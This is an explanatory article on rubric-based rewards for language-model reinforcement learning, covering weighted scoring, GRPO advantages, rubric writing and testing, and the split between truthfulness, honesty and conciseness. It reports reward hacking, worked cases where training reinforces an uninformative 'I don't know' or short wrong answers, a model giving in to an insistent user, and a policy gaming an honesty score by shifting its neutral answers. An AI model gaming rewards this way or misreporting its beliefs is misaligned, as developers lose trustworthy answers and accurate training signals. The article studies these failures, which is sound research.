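# Rubric-based rewards for language models: training on several graded criteria at once

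## What a rubric reward is and how it trains a model

A rubric reward is a training signal for language models, computed from an answer's scores on several written criteria. One criterion might be that the answer is true, another that it is short. The criteria and their weights form the rubric. A judge, normally a second language model, scores the answer on each criterion. A rule called aggregation then combines the scores into one number, and training makes answers with high numbers more likely.

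*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the term "rubric" to educational measurement, where a rubric turns an unspoken sense of good work into standards that a second marker can apply. Chen and colleagues sort rubrics by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric gives one overall mark, an analytic rubric gives a separate mark for each dimension, and an atomic rubric gives a yes or no on each of many small propositions. They regard the holistic kind as a forerunner of true rubrics, since a single overall mark doesn't show the reasons for it.

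### Preferences, checkable answers and the gap between them

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and it writes an answer by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities. In reinforcement learning, each answer receives a number, called the reward, and an update shifts the probabilities towards answers with higher rewards. The policy has no correct answer to copy, and the reward is its only information about quality during this stage, so what it learns depends heavily on how the reward is determined.

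For several years the reward came mostly from human preferences. Developers sample two or more answers to a prompt, a person picks the best one, and after many thousands of such choices the developers train a reward model to predict them. The reward model then scores new answers without human input. This works in any domain, because people can compare almost anything. Wolfe's *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL* describes the drawbacks. The method needs a large volume of comparisons, and each comparison reduces every aspect of quality to one label, so a developer who wants more accuracy and less charm can only adjust the data. Reward models also learn incidental patterns in the data, and *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) names answer length, formatting quirks and annotator biases.

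The other source is an answer that a program can check. For a math problem, the program compares the final result with the known one; for a coding problem, it runs the tests. These checks are much harder to fool than a learned reward model, so developers can train for longer and on more data before something goes wrong. Wolfe credits this kind of training with much of the recent progress in reasoning models, but it requires tasks with a clear right answer.

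Many requests to language models fall between those that suit a binary correctness check and those that suit a preference ranking. For a question about a child's fever, a doctor could name half a dozen things that a good reply must contain and two or three that it must avoid. No program can test for them, and a preference ranking doesn't show which of them a reply got right. A rubric lists these criteria, and a language model judge checks the reply against each one. Gunjal and colleagues describe this as a middle ground between the two methods. The drawback is that a judge with biases of its own replaces the deterministic check. There is also a risk of reward hacking, in which the policy raises its measured reward while moving away from the quality that the reward was meant to measure. Wolfe argues that detailed criteria lower this risk, though they do not remove it.

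### The weighted sum

The basic formula is a weighted average:

r = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, s₁ is the judge's score for the answer on the first criterion, w₁ is the weight of that criterion, and so on. Gunjal and colleagues score each criterion 0 or 1. *DR Tulu* (2025), which trains a model to research questions with search tools, also allows a score of 0.5. *Dr.Credit* (2026), also on research agents, allows any score from 0 to 1 and requires weights of zero or more, so the reward also stays between 0 and 1.

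Rewarding a checkable answer is the simplest case of the same formula: k is 1, the single criterion has a weight of 1, and a program scores the answer by comparing it with the known solution. Gunjal and colleagues make this point to show that rubric training extends the older method rather than competing with it. A system that already trains a model on mathematics can use a rubric reward instead by changing only how the reward is calculated.

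Some accounts, such as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026), leave out the denominator and write the reward as a plain weighted sum. Gunjal and colleagues divide by the total weight because one prompt may have seven criteria and another twenty, and without the division the second prompt would produce larger rewards just because its list is longer.

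A weighted average lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another, and this matters more than the choice of scale. If truth is one of three equally weighted criteria, a false answer that meets the other two earns 2/3, the same as a true answer that misses one of the others. Whether that is acceptable depends on the criteria. There are other ways to combine scores, such as giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score.

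### Group relative policy optimization

To update the policy, the training procedure needs each answer's advantage, which is how much better or worse the answer scored than expected from this policy on this prompt. The reward alone does not determine how far to move the policy, or even in which direction, because a score of 0.7 may be the best the policy can do on a hard prompt and the worst it can do on an easy one.

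An older and widely used algorithm, proximal policy optimization, gets the expected reward from a second network, the value model, which learns to predict the reward. This network is typically about as large as the policy, so training needs much more memory and computation. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which reduces both by dropping the value model and comparing each answer with other answers to the same prompt. One round goes as follows.

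1. The current policy produces a group of answers to one prompt. DeepSeek used 64 per question in its mathematics experiments; Gunjal and colleagues used 16.
2. Each answer receives a reward. In rubric training, the judge scores every criterion and the formula above combines the scores.
3. Subtract the mean reward of the group from each reward. Answers above the mean come out positive, answers below it negative.
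4. Divide by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, a measure of how widely they spread. The result is the advantage of each answer.
5. Update the policy so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size.

In symbols, the advantage of answer i is Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / (standard deviation).

In the last step, the algorithm divides each token's probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that generated it, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. Training adjusts the policy to raise the total across tokens. Two mechanisms limit how far the policy moves in a single round. Once a token's ratio has moved outside a narrow band around 1 in the direction the advantage favours, moving it further does not raise the total. A separate penalty grows as the policy drifts from a reference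 copy of itself.

In the basic form of GRPO, every token in an answer gets the same advantage. If a reply contains nine good sentences and one false one, the update raises or lowers the probability of all ten together. The individual criterion scores could have shown where the fault lay, but they are summed into a single reward before the update. The algorithm can still learn to distinguish good sentences from bad ones, but only statistically, from many answers in which they appear in different combinations.

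Each answer's reward is compared with the mean of its group, so the model learns nothing from a group in which all answers earn the same reward. The mathematics training in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. A rubric tends to produce fewer groups with identical rewards, since several criteria allow more distinct totals than a single right-or-wrong check, but the extra distinctions may not be worth learning from.

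In standard GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation (step 4) cancels the denominator in the previous section's formula. All the answers in a group are graded on the same rubric, so dividing by its total weight scales their rewards by the same factor and leaves the advantages unchanged after step 4. The denominator does affect the advantages in variants that omit this step. The *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) from Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, gives one such variant, which subtracts the group mean from each reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

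### Four answers to one question

Suppose someone asks what year the Suez Canal opened, which was 1869. The rubric has three equally weighted criteria, each scored 0 or 1: truthfulness (the answer contains no false claim), honesty (the answer matches what the model believes) and conciseness. Because sampling is random, a model that has not reliably learned the date can produce four quite different answers.

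Answer A gives the right year within three paragraphs of canal history. Answer B gives only the right year. Answer C briefly states a wrong year as fact, although the model does not believe it. Answer D is a truthful "I don't know".

| Answer | Truthfulness | Honesty | Conciseness | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: true but long | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 | −0.30 |
| B: true and short | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.90 |
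| C: false, insincere and short | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | −1.51 |
| D: "I don't know" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.90 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.276. For A, then, the advantage is (0.667 − 0.75) / 0.276, or about −0.30. (This is the population standard deviation, which divides by the four answers. Some software divides by three instead, which would shrink every advantage here by about 13 per cent and change no sign.)

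B and D earn the same reward. The refusal makes no false claim, reports the model's state accurately, and is short, so it meets every criterion, none of which requires an answer. Changing the weights cannot help, because a response that meets every criterion earns 1 under any weights. The update reinforces "1869" and "I don't know" equally, but "I don't know" fits any question, while a answer like "1869" requires the right year. Only a change in the criteria, such as adding one that rewards answering, can separate the two.

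Training makes A less likely, even though it is true and honest. If truthfulness were the only criterion, A, B and D would each have an advantage of +0.58, and C would have one of −1.73. Adding the conciseness criterion made A's advantage negative. This may be what the developer wanted, since B contains the same fact without the padding and the policy is moving towards B. But every token in A has the same advantage of −0.30, including those that state the correct year. The correct year becomes more likely overall only because B was also in the group.

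The same answer can get a very different advantage depending on the other answers in its group. If a second copy of B replaces C, the rewards become 2/3, 1, 1 and 1. A still earns 2/3, but its advantage falls from −0.30 to −1.73 because the other three answers all score 1. Now suppose that on a harder question the policy produces C and three long answers that are equally false and insincere. C earns 1/3 and the others 0, which gives C an advantage of +1.73. All four answers are wrong, but the update trains the policy to give short wrong answers. A single check for truth would have given all four the same score and taught the policy nothing, which is the better outcome in this case.

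The judge's scores in the table are all correct. The odd results come from the choice of criteria and the arithmetic of the group.

### From general rules to rubrics for each prompt

Researchers were grading separate qualities before the term "rubric reward" came into use. In 2022 DeepMind trained a dialogue agent, Sparrow, with a list of rules in plain language, and asked human raters about each rule separately as well as which reply they preferred. In the same year Anthropic published constitutional AI, in which a language model did much of the rating, using a written list of principles to criticise answers and choose between them. Wolfe explains why this approach appeals for safety training. Developers often revise their safety rules, and each revision makes some of the preference data out of date. Editing a list is much cheaper than paying people to compare answers again.

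In their 2023 work on fine-grained human feedback, Wu and colleagues kept human annotators but trained separate reward models for separate faults, including false statements, irrelevant material and missing information. They gave a reward after each segment of an answer, such as a sentence, instead of one at the end. In 2024, OpenAI introduced Rule Based Rewards, which Shan and Shao single out for showing that developers can compose natural-language rules directly into a reward for safety training. The principles and rules of these years were mostly general, fixed in advance and applied to whatever the user asked.

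In 2025, researchers began writing a rubric for each prompt, first for evaluation and then for training. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations, came with criteria that physicians had written for each conversation. Gunjal and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, turned checklists of that kind into a training reward, first in medicine and science. Shan and Shao describe a constitution as a prior, a general view of what matters before anyone has seen the question, and a prompt-specific rubric as what that view becomes once the question is known. Wolfe doubts that any single paper deserves the credit and says rubrics emerged gradually as people wrote more and more detailed instructions for model judges. That seems right, given how many groups arrived at much the same formula within a year or so.

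### Which developers report training on rubrics

Several developers of large models now describe the method in their own technical reports. These reports are good evidence that the method is used but weak evidence of its effect, because many other things also shape the finished model and its benchmark scores don't isolate the rubric's contribution. Most of the controlled comparisons use far smaller models. Gunjal and colleagues, for instance, trained Qwen2.5-7B, which has seven billion parameters, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

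DeepSeek goes furthest, saying in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it has given up conventional reward models altogether for a family of models whose largest member has 1.6 trillion parameters. For tasks that are hard to check, it prepares rubric-guided training data and uses the policy itself as the judge, so that reinforcement learning improves the policy's grading and answering together. DeepSeek reports that this gives very robust scoring and needs only a small set of human annotations. It trained a set of specialist models this way with GRPO, then used distillation instead of a further mixed round of reinforcement learning to produce the final models. One worry is that the same network now writes and grades the answers. Wolfe's list of known biases in model judges includes a preference for their own output and trouble grading questions they could not have answered themselves. A judge that shares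 all its weights with the policy seems at least as exposed to both problems as any other judge.

Moonshot began earlier with Kimi K2, released in 2025, which used what the company calls a self-critique rubric reward for open-ended writing. For Kimi K2.5, it extended graded judging to coding agents, search agents and agents that produce finished artifacts, while keeping rule-based rewards for checkable tasks. The criteria include helpfulness, relevance to the context, a suitable level of detail, strict adherence to instructions and the appearance of what the agent makes. Moonshot says it uses several alternative rubrics for different kinds of task to limit reward hacking and keep the policy from overfitting to one rubric.

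In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), the Qwen team at Alibaba trains a model to predict what a computer environment will return when an agent acts in it. A judge scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on five dimensions, and the reward is the sum of the scores, which ranges from 5 to 25. If the judge fails to return a valid score, the reward is 0. Some of the data also comes with a program that tests the prediction directly and awards 0 or 25. The team mixes the rubric and program rewards in a nine-to-one ratio, and includes the program reward as an objective check to guard against reward hacking.

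*GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes a less closely related method. Its developers divide the quality of general answers into foundational correctness, emotional intelligence and task-specific quality, and supervise all three with a mix of fixed rules, trained reward models and language models that write out an evaluation. They consider the written evaluations harder to exploit but less consistent from one grading to the next, so they did not rely on them alone.

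## Writing the criteria

In the Suez example, three short criteria let a refusal earn as much reward as the correct year. Such problems start before training, when a developer decides whether to write one rubric for all prompts or one for each, who will write it, and how to divide and word the criteria. Gunjal and colleagues tested several of these choices by training the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on different rewards, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. GPT-4o wrote the rubrics for about 20,000 medical prompts, and o3-mini wrote them for about 20,000 science prompts. The researchers asked for 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, but the published rubrics average 7.5. Each criterion is labeled essential, important, optional or, if it covers a common mistake, pitfall.

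### One general rubric or one for each prompt

A general rubric takes little work to write and is easy to inspect. Developers want some qualities, such as truthfulness, honesty and conciseness, in almost every answer, and a single rubric lets them redefine any of these by editing one line. Nobody can read 20,000 separate rubrics, so mistakes in them tend to go uncorrected.

Gunjal and colleagues tried a general rubric of four equally weighted criteria: the answer is correct, covers every essential part of the question, is concise and meets the user's practical needs. It worked less well than the prompt-specific rubrics. They attribute this to general criteria missing what a particular question requires and the common mistakes on it. One of their medical prompts is about how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis (too much acid in the blood) should receive in the first four hours,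 given his blood values. A judge using the general rubric has to know the right dose, whereas the prompt-specific rubric includes it, about 150 mEq (milliequivalents), so the judge only has to look for it in the answer.

This comparison didn't isolate the effect of generality, because the prompt-specific rubrics also had more criteria, and the models that wrote them were given a reference answer they could treat as correct. No run combined general and prompt-specific criteria, though that seems the obvious thing to try.

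Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of turning a prompt-specific rubric into a single score. The first is a weighted sum, with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.9 for pitfalls, 0.7 for important criteria and 0.3 for optional ones. In the second, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one overall rating from 1 to 10. The overall rating gave the strongest results. Compared with a judge that rates answers without a rubric, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The weighted sum is easier to interpret because a developer can see which criteria an answer failed, but Gunjal and colleagues found fixed weights brittle and hard to tune. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the larger gain may come from learning to produce answers that this particular judge rates highly. GPQA-Diamond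 is less susceptible to this problem because its questions have fixed correct answers.

### Experts or a model as the author

Expert rubrics are slow and expensive to produce. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) notes that a single dataset can require hundreds of physicians or bankers. A model can write a rubric for any prompt at a small fraction of the cost, but it often leaves out what an expert would consider most important.

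*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared how well the same judge picks the better of two answers with a rubric it wrote itself and with one written by human experts. The benchmark has 1,147 prompts, each with two answers and a human verdict on which is better. The pairs were chosen to be difficult, and in many of them the worse answer is longer or better formatted. DeepSeek-v3.2 agreed with the human verdict on 57.8% of pairs with its own rubric and on 84.9% with the human one. Across seven judge models the gap ranged from 22 to 28 points, and neither sampling more rubrics nor refining them closed it.

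In that study, five automatic methods that used models to write rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria, and more than half of the criteria each method produced matched nothing in the human rubric. CheckEval, which recovered the most, starts from general criteria that people have written. This suggests it is reasonable for people to choose the general qualities and for a model to work out what they require for each prompt.

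Some of the omissions lead a judge to penalise honest answers. In one case from Zhang and colleagues, a user wants Java code that converts SQL database queries to MongoDB's format in "all the cases". The human rubric requires the answer to admit that this is unrealistic and to state which cases it covers. The model-written rubric requires particular libraries and complete coverage, so it passes an answer that falsely claims to handle everything and fails the honest one. In another case, a user asks what 120,000 will come to after 30 years of saving but gives no interest rate. The model-written rubric favours an answer that assumes 3% over one that asks for the rate. A policy trained on rubrics like these would learn to invent missing figures.

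Gunjal and colleagues found no such gap after training. Their policy scored 34.8% on HealthBench with human-written rubrics and 35.9% with model-written ones. But the model that wrote their rubrics had reference answers, which Zhang's models did not, and HealthBench was not built by selecting answer pairs that mislead a judge. Model-written rubrics may be good enough for ordinary questions with a reliable reference answer but fail on questions with a false premise or missing information.

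Model-written rubrics can also be too easy. *PanCanBench* (2026) found that 22 models answering questions about pancreatic cancer scored 17.9 points higher on average with AI-generated rubrics than with human-curated ones, and the best reached 95.2%. The ranking of the models hardly changed, so an easy rubric may be enough for a leaderboard, but it is more of a problem in GRPO training. If nearly all the answers in a group meet every criterion, the few remaining differences in score may be judge errors, which GRPO magnifies when it divides by the group's small standard deviation.

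Models write better criteria when they are given example answers or rubrics to work from. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues) shows the model a preferred and a rejected answer and asks it to identify what separates them. The model writes hard rules, which come directly from the prompt, and principles, which describe less explicit qualities such as sound reasoning. The method then discards rubrics that don't lead a judge to pick the preferred answer. *RubricRAG* (2026) retrieves human rubrics for similar prompts as examples, which brings the model's criteria closer to the human ones.

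### With or without a reference answer

Gunjal and colleagues measured the value of reference answers by training on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing on 1,000 others. In all four runs below, the judge gave each answer a single overall rating.

| Reward | No reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rating, no rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rating guided by a model-written rubric | 32.0% | 35.9% |

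The judge sees the reference in the top row, but only the rubric's writer sees it in the bottom row. A reference adds 7.8 points to the plain rating and 3.9 to the rubric. The authors describe even their weakest rubric run as significantly better than the plain rating with a reference, but the difference is only 0.3 points. On this evidence, a rubric written without a reference helps about as much as a reference without a rubric.

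The 1.1-point gap between the model-written rubrics with references and the human-written ones is too small to rank them, because another run in the same paper, apparently with the same set-up as the 35.9% run, scored 37.2%. The choice of rubric-writing model also made a modest difference. Without references, rubrics from Qwen models with 7, 32 and 72 billion parameters led to scores of 31.9%, 31.1% and 32.7%, and GPT-4o's led to 34.2%. Rubrics from the smaller o3-mini led to 32.4% without references and 35.9% with them.

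However, a rubric inherits the faults of its reference. Once "about 150 mEq" is an essential criterion, a policy loses reward for any other dose, even if its response justifies that dose well. Expert answers are not always a good standard. Tkachenko and colleagues found that the human-written answers in HealthBench do not score highly on HealthBench's own rubrics, so they gave these answers to their rubric writer as examples rather than as ideal answers. Consistent with this, Gunjal also found that training the policy to imitate the expert answers directly produced a score of only 20.4%.

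A reference answer doesn't prevent a bad question from leading to bad criteria. One published science prompt asks how "immulcifiers" affect solubility, presumably meaning emulsifiers. The reference answer doesn't mention the word and states only that boric acid dissolves better in ethanol than in benzene. The rubric nevertheless includes a criterion for explaining what immulcifiers do, weighted 4 out of 5, and has no criterion for noticing that the word is wrong.

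### How finely to split the criteria

The usual advice is to make every criterion atomic, so that it tests one thing. If a criterion requires a summary to be clear, accurate and engaging, a judge can't consistently score a summary that is accurate but dull. Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, argue that developers can take this advice too far. They work at Surge AI, which sells expert-written data, and they recommend "maximum viable atomicity", meaning the smallest unit that still has meaning by itself. Smaller criteria give partial credit to wrong answers that resemble the right one.

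For example, suppose a developer splits the bicarbonate question's criterion "recommends about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours" into four: the answer names sodium bicarbonate, gives a dose in mEq, refers to the first four hours, and puts the dose at about 150. An answer that recommends 780 mEq, the full calculated amount, over the first four hours would meet three of the four, whereas it would earn nothing for the dose under the original criterion. The reference answer advises against giving the full amount at once because rapid correction is risky. If the other answers in the group are vaguer and score lower, GRPO makes the dangerous one more likely.

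Splitting has other drawbacks. Four criteria about the dose give the dose four times the weight unless the developer adjusts for it, and every extra verdict is another chance for the judge to make a mistake. Tkachenko and colleagues therefore recommend using the fewest criteria that separate good answers from bad ones and cover the failures that matter. Automatic methods such as the recursive decomposition in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) have to handle the overlap that repeated splitting creates. A developer can instead keep a broad criterion and describe several levels of performance on it. Shan and Shao regard this as a middle ground between a coarse yes or no and a free-text critique.

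A longer rubric can still be better. In Gunjal and colleagues' tests, the full rubric led to a HealthBench score of 37.2%, compared with 34.9% for a rubric with only the essential criteria. Additional criteria add information when they cover new aspects of an answer, but splitting an existing criterion may only add partial credit.

Mehta and colleagues also warn against taking a prompt too literally. In their example, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while summarising an economics article in fluent Spanish. A literal rubric would reward lists of beginner vocabulary. Before writing any criteria, their experts read several model answers and restate in their own words what the user wants and why. Zhang and colleagues instead hid the answers from their annotators so that the criteria could not favour particular ones. That makes sense for a benchmark, but there is a good case for showing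 annotators the answers when the criteria will be used for training, because a reward is useful only if it distinguishes between the answers the policy gives.

To test their approach, Mehta and colleagues built ComplexConstraints, a public benchmark of 75 prompts with 1,559 criteria, and a separate training set of 1,000 prompts. Experts wrote 10 to 40 criteria for each prompt. Training Qwen3-4B on about 900 of the training prompts, with GPT-5-mini as the judge, raised the share of criteria it met on held-out prompts from 57.9% to 73.4%. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored 73.9% without this training. The small model also improved on two benchmarks from other groups, by 8.4 and 10.1 points. The result shows that careful expert rubrics work, but it comes from a single training run. Mehta and colleagues did not compare these rubrics with model-written or more finely split criteria,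 so the argument against excessive splitting still rests on reasoning like the bicarbonate example.

### How to phrase penalties

A developer can word a penalty in two ways. One criterion describes the fault and has a negative weight, so the judge's "yes" costs points. The other describes the absence of the fault and has a positive weight. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* treats the two as interchangeable, and for the arithmetic they are. Let f be 1 if the fault is present and 0 if it is not. The first version adds −w·f to the score and the second adds w·(1 − f), which equals w − w·f. The extra w is the same for every answer, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the group mean. (This fails if the developer cuts rewards off at zero.)

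The wording does affect the judge. Meeting a criterion with a negative weight counts against the answer, and judges need explicit instructions to grade it correctly. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses a HealthBench-style grading prompt that tells the judge to report whether the criterion is met, not whether the answer is good. *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, explains the same point over several paragraphs. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) revises rubrics during training and has to remind the model rewriting them that a penalty worded as "fails to", like any other penalty, applies when the criterion is met.

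*Same Rule, Different Verdicts* (Han and Kim, 2026) tests how much the wording of a criterion changes a judge's verdict. Han and Kim wrote 12 criteria for emotional-support conversations, each as a plain requirement and as a negated sentence with the same meaning. Six low-cost judges changed their verdict between the two versions in 12.1% of cases in English and 14.1% in Korean. One Korean criterion required that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". The judge correctly identified a summary, then marked the criterion as violated. On the constructed test cases, a larger model, Claude Opus 5.5, never changed its verdict in English and changed it in 3.5% of cases in Korean. The study measures consistency and has no human labels, but when two equivalent criteria get different verdicts, at least one verdict is wrong. Han and Kim recommend affirmative wording where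 possible, at least for Korean rubrics, and the advice seems sound for any low-cost judge.

The pitfalls in Gunjal and colleagues' data show how easily a rubric can mix criteria that describe a fault with criteria that describe avoiding one. The paper says pitfalls are worded positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation". But a pitfall in the published bicarbonate rubric reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", while one in the boric acid rubric says the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something. Both have a weight of −1, so read literally, the first subtracts a point for a fault and the second subtracts a point for avoiding one. Giving both a positive weight would fix the second but make the first reward a fault. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all pitfalls, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that models are poor at predicting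 which mistakes matter, but the inconsistent wording may also have contributed.

Affirmative wording doesn't change what a criterion rewards. "Avoids misinformation" is still an absence criterion, so an empty answer meets it. Mehta and colleagues handle this in the formula, which allows criteria that subtract points when an answer violates them and add none when it complies. The ComplexConstraints run didn't use this option.

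### One criterion rewritten in steps

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine ways a rubric can fail, based on expert critiques of 85 rubrics. This invented criterion for the bicarbonate question has several of these faults: "The answer gives safe, appropriate dosing advice and does not fail to mention the risks."

1. Separate the dose from the warning, since an answer can get one right and the other wrong. This leaves "gives safe, appropriate dosing advice" and "does not fail to mention the risks".
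2. Replace "safe" and "appropriate", which leave the standard to the judge, with the expected answer: "Recommends about 150 mEq of sodium bicarbonate over the first four hours." Keep the amount and the period together.
3. Turn the double negative into a plain statement and name the risk: "States that correcting the acidosis too quickly can harm the patient."
4. Settle the likely borderline case. A good answer may calculate the full 780 mEq before recommending less, and a judge might fail it for mentioning the larger number. Add: "The answer may state the full amount if it recommends only the partial dose at first."
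5. Test both criteria on a good answer, then change 150 to 780 and delete the warning. Both verdicts should change.

The figure of 150 comes from the dataset's reference answer, so a physician should check it before anyone trains on it.

The last step is a test that Mehta and colleagues apply to every criterion. The criterion's author grades a reference answer by hand and checks that the judge's verdict matches. The author then edits the answer so that the correct verdict flips, and checks that the judge's verdict flips too. One of their criteria required a poet to "avoid alliteration", and the judge flagged the words "his heart". Limiting the rule to repeated consonants at the start of stressed syllables fixed the error, and the judge then gave the right verdict on both versions of the answer.

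Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, show why both directions matter. They reversed the meaning of HealthBench criteria without changing the answers. Their judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict in only 16.8% of cases for one model's answers and 32.2% for another's. Some reversed criteria may not have been exact opposites, and the judge is a small, old model. But a developer who tested only good answers would have missed the problem.

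### Testing a rubric before training

A criterion can be clear and easy to grade but have little to do with the task. Aich and colleagues, most of them at the data company Snorkel AI, adapt tests from educational measurement to evaluate a rubric without training a model on it.

They measure relevance with the content validity ratio, which dates from 1975. A panel votes on whether each criterion is essential, and the ratio is (n − N/2) / (N/2), where N is the panel size and n is the number of "essential" votes. It runs from −1 to 1. Four votes out of five give 0.6, and two out of five give −0.2. Here the panel is five expert profiles that GPT-5.5 generates for the task, such as a cardiologist and a documentation auditor for a question about emergency heart care.

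To test coverage, the simulated experts list the task's objectives and give each a weight. The test then compares these weights with each objective's share of the rubric's total weight. A rubric that puts most of its points on formatting scores badly even if every criterion is relevant.

The third test mixes the real criteria with decoys, including criteria from a neighbouring subject and generic statements about quality, and rates them all for relevance in the same way. If the real criteria score no higher than the generic statements, little in the rubric is specific to this task.

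Aich and colleagues tested these and related measures by damaging 60 expert-written rubrics in known ways. A simple classifier using the measures identified the type of damage 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 when it read the rubric and named the fault directly. However, the classifier could compare each damaged rubric with the original, which a developer with a new rubric cannot do. Bundling several criteria into one also raised the average relevance score, because a broad criterion covers more of the task. Optimising a rubric for average relevance therefore favours bundled criteria, which judges find hard to score.

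The paper also reports that 10 of 48 expert rubrics gave more weight to criteria that the panel considered less essential. This is a reason to check the weights, but the panel was simulated, and the human experts may have been right. The paper does not include an experiment that trains a policy on the good and damaged rubrics to see how much the faults matter, but proposes this as the next step.

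Tkachenko and colleagues, at Handshake AI, test criteria on sample answers. They collect answers from a strong model and a weak one, and remove any criterion that the weak model passes clearly more often. They also have a model write deliberately bad answers, and others designed to satisfy every existing criterion. A reviewer model that isn't shown the rubric looks for defects and omissions in these answers, and its findings become new criteria. Comparing the two models' answers assumes that the strong model is better in every respect. If the strong model writes longer answers, the test could remove a sound criterion for conciseness.

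The training experiment by Tkachenko and colleagues is the most direct evidence that working on a rubric before training improves the trained model. They trained Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench prompts, using rubrics from their system and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite as the judge, then graded it on 500 other prompts using the physicians' rubrics. It scored 4.5% higher, in relative terms, than the same model trained on rubrics from the recursive decomposition method, and the advantage remained when two other judges regraded the answers. The experiment compares two complete procedures, so it doesn't show which check made the difference. They still recommend that experts review every rubric their system produces.

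## Truthfulness, honesty and conciseness as separate criteria

The Suez example relied on a judge scoring each of its three criteria correctly. Each requires a different comparison. For truthfulness, the judge compares the answer with the facts. For honesty, the judge compares it with what the model believes and how sure the model is. For conciseness, the judge compares the answer's length with what the question needs.

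### How the three come apart

*Representation Engineering* (2023), a paper on the internal states of language models, distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. A truthful model's assertions are correct, whether or not it believes them, while an honest model asserts only what it believes, which may be wrong. A model's "belief" here can mean the answer it gives consistently when the prompt doesn't push it towards another.

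Digging on the Suez Canal began in 1859, ten years before it opened, so a model could easily confuse the two dates.

| The model believes | It answers | Truthful | Honest | How this can happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1869 | "1869" | yes | yes | The model knows the date and gives it |
| 1859 | "1869" | yes | no | The user guesses 1869 and the model agrees |
| 1859 | "1859" | no | yes | The model makes a sincere error |
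| 1869 | "1859" | no | no | The user insists on 1859 and the model gives in |

Each of these answers can be short or come with three paragraphs of canal history, which makes eight combinations. If the history is accurate, the padding affects only conciseness. But every extra sentence could be false, so a truthfulness criterion that forbids false claims already favours short answers to some extent.

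Some answers are hard to classify in the table. If a model could give the correct date but answers "I don't know", it makes no false claim about the canal but misreports its own knowledge. The developer has to decide whether truthfulness covers claims about the model itself. A model that assigns only 60% probability to 1869 but gives that date without qualification is truthful but only partly honest, because it leaves out its uncertainty.

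*Representation Engineering* divides false answers into capability failures, where the model expresses a mistaken belief, and dishonesty, where it doesn't express the belief it has. A truthfulness criterion penalises both equally, although they need different remedies. Better knowledge corrects a mistaken belief, but it doesn't stop a model from agreeing with an insistent user when it believes otherwise.

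A word limit is the easiest way to score conciseness, because a program can check it. However, the same limit won't suit both the Suez question, which needs only a year, and the bicarbonate question, which needs a dose, a period and a warning. A better criterion might be that every sentence either answers the question or prevents a likely misunderstanding. Without the second part, a judge could penalise a caveat as padding even when honesty requires it.

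### What stands in for belief

The table contains two answers of "1869", one honest and one not, and two of "1859" that differ in the same way. A judge that sees only the question and the answer has no basis for scoring the honest one higher, so developers have to measure something else that tends to go with honesty.

Honesty can be measured by checking a model's consistency. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) asks a model about the same fact with a prompt that pressures it to deceive and with a neutral prompt. A language model identifies the position each reply takes, and further checks confirm that the tested model holds its neutral position consistently. The benchmark scores honesty by comparing the statement made under pressure with the neutral one, and accuracy by comparing the neutral one with the facts. This is a good way to test a finished model, but as a training reward it would require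 extra samples for every prompt, and the policy could raise its honesty score by changing its neutral answers to match its false ones.

*Alignment for Honesty* (2023) infers what a model believes from whether its answers are correct. It assumes that when a widely used model gets a general-knowledge question wrong, it has probably made something up rather than learned a false belief. It also assumes that models don't usually give wrong answers to questions they can answer, unless a special prompt, fine-tuning or context leads them to. These assumptions are reasonable for trivia but less reliable for popular misconceptions, which a model may have learned as facts, and they fail under the kind of pressure that MASK applies.

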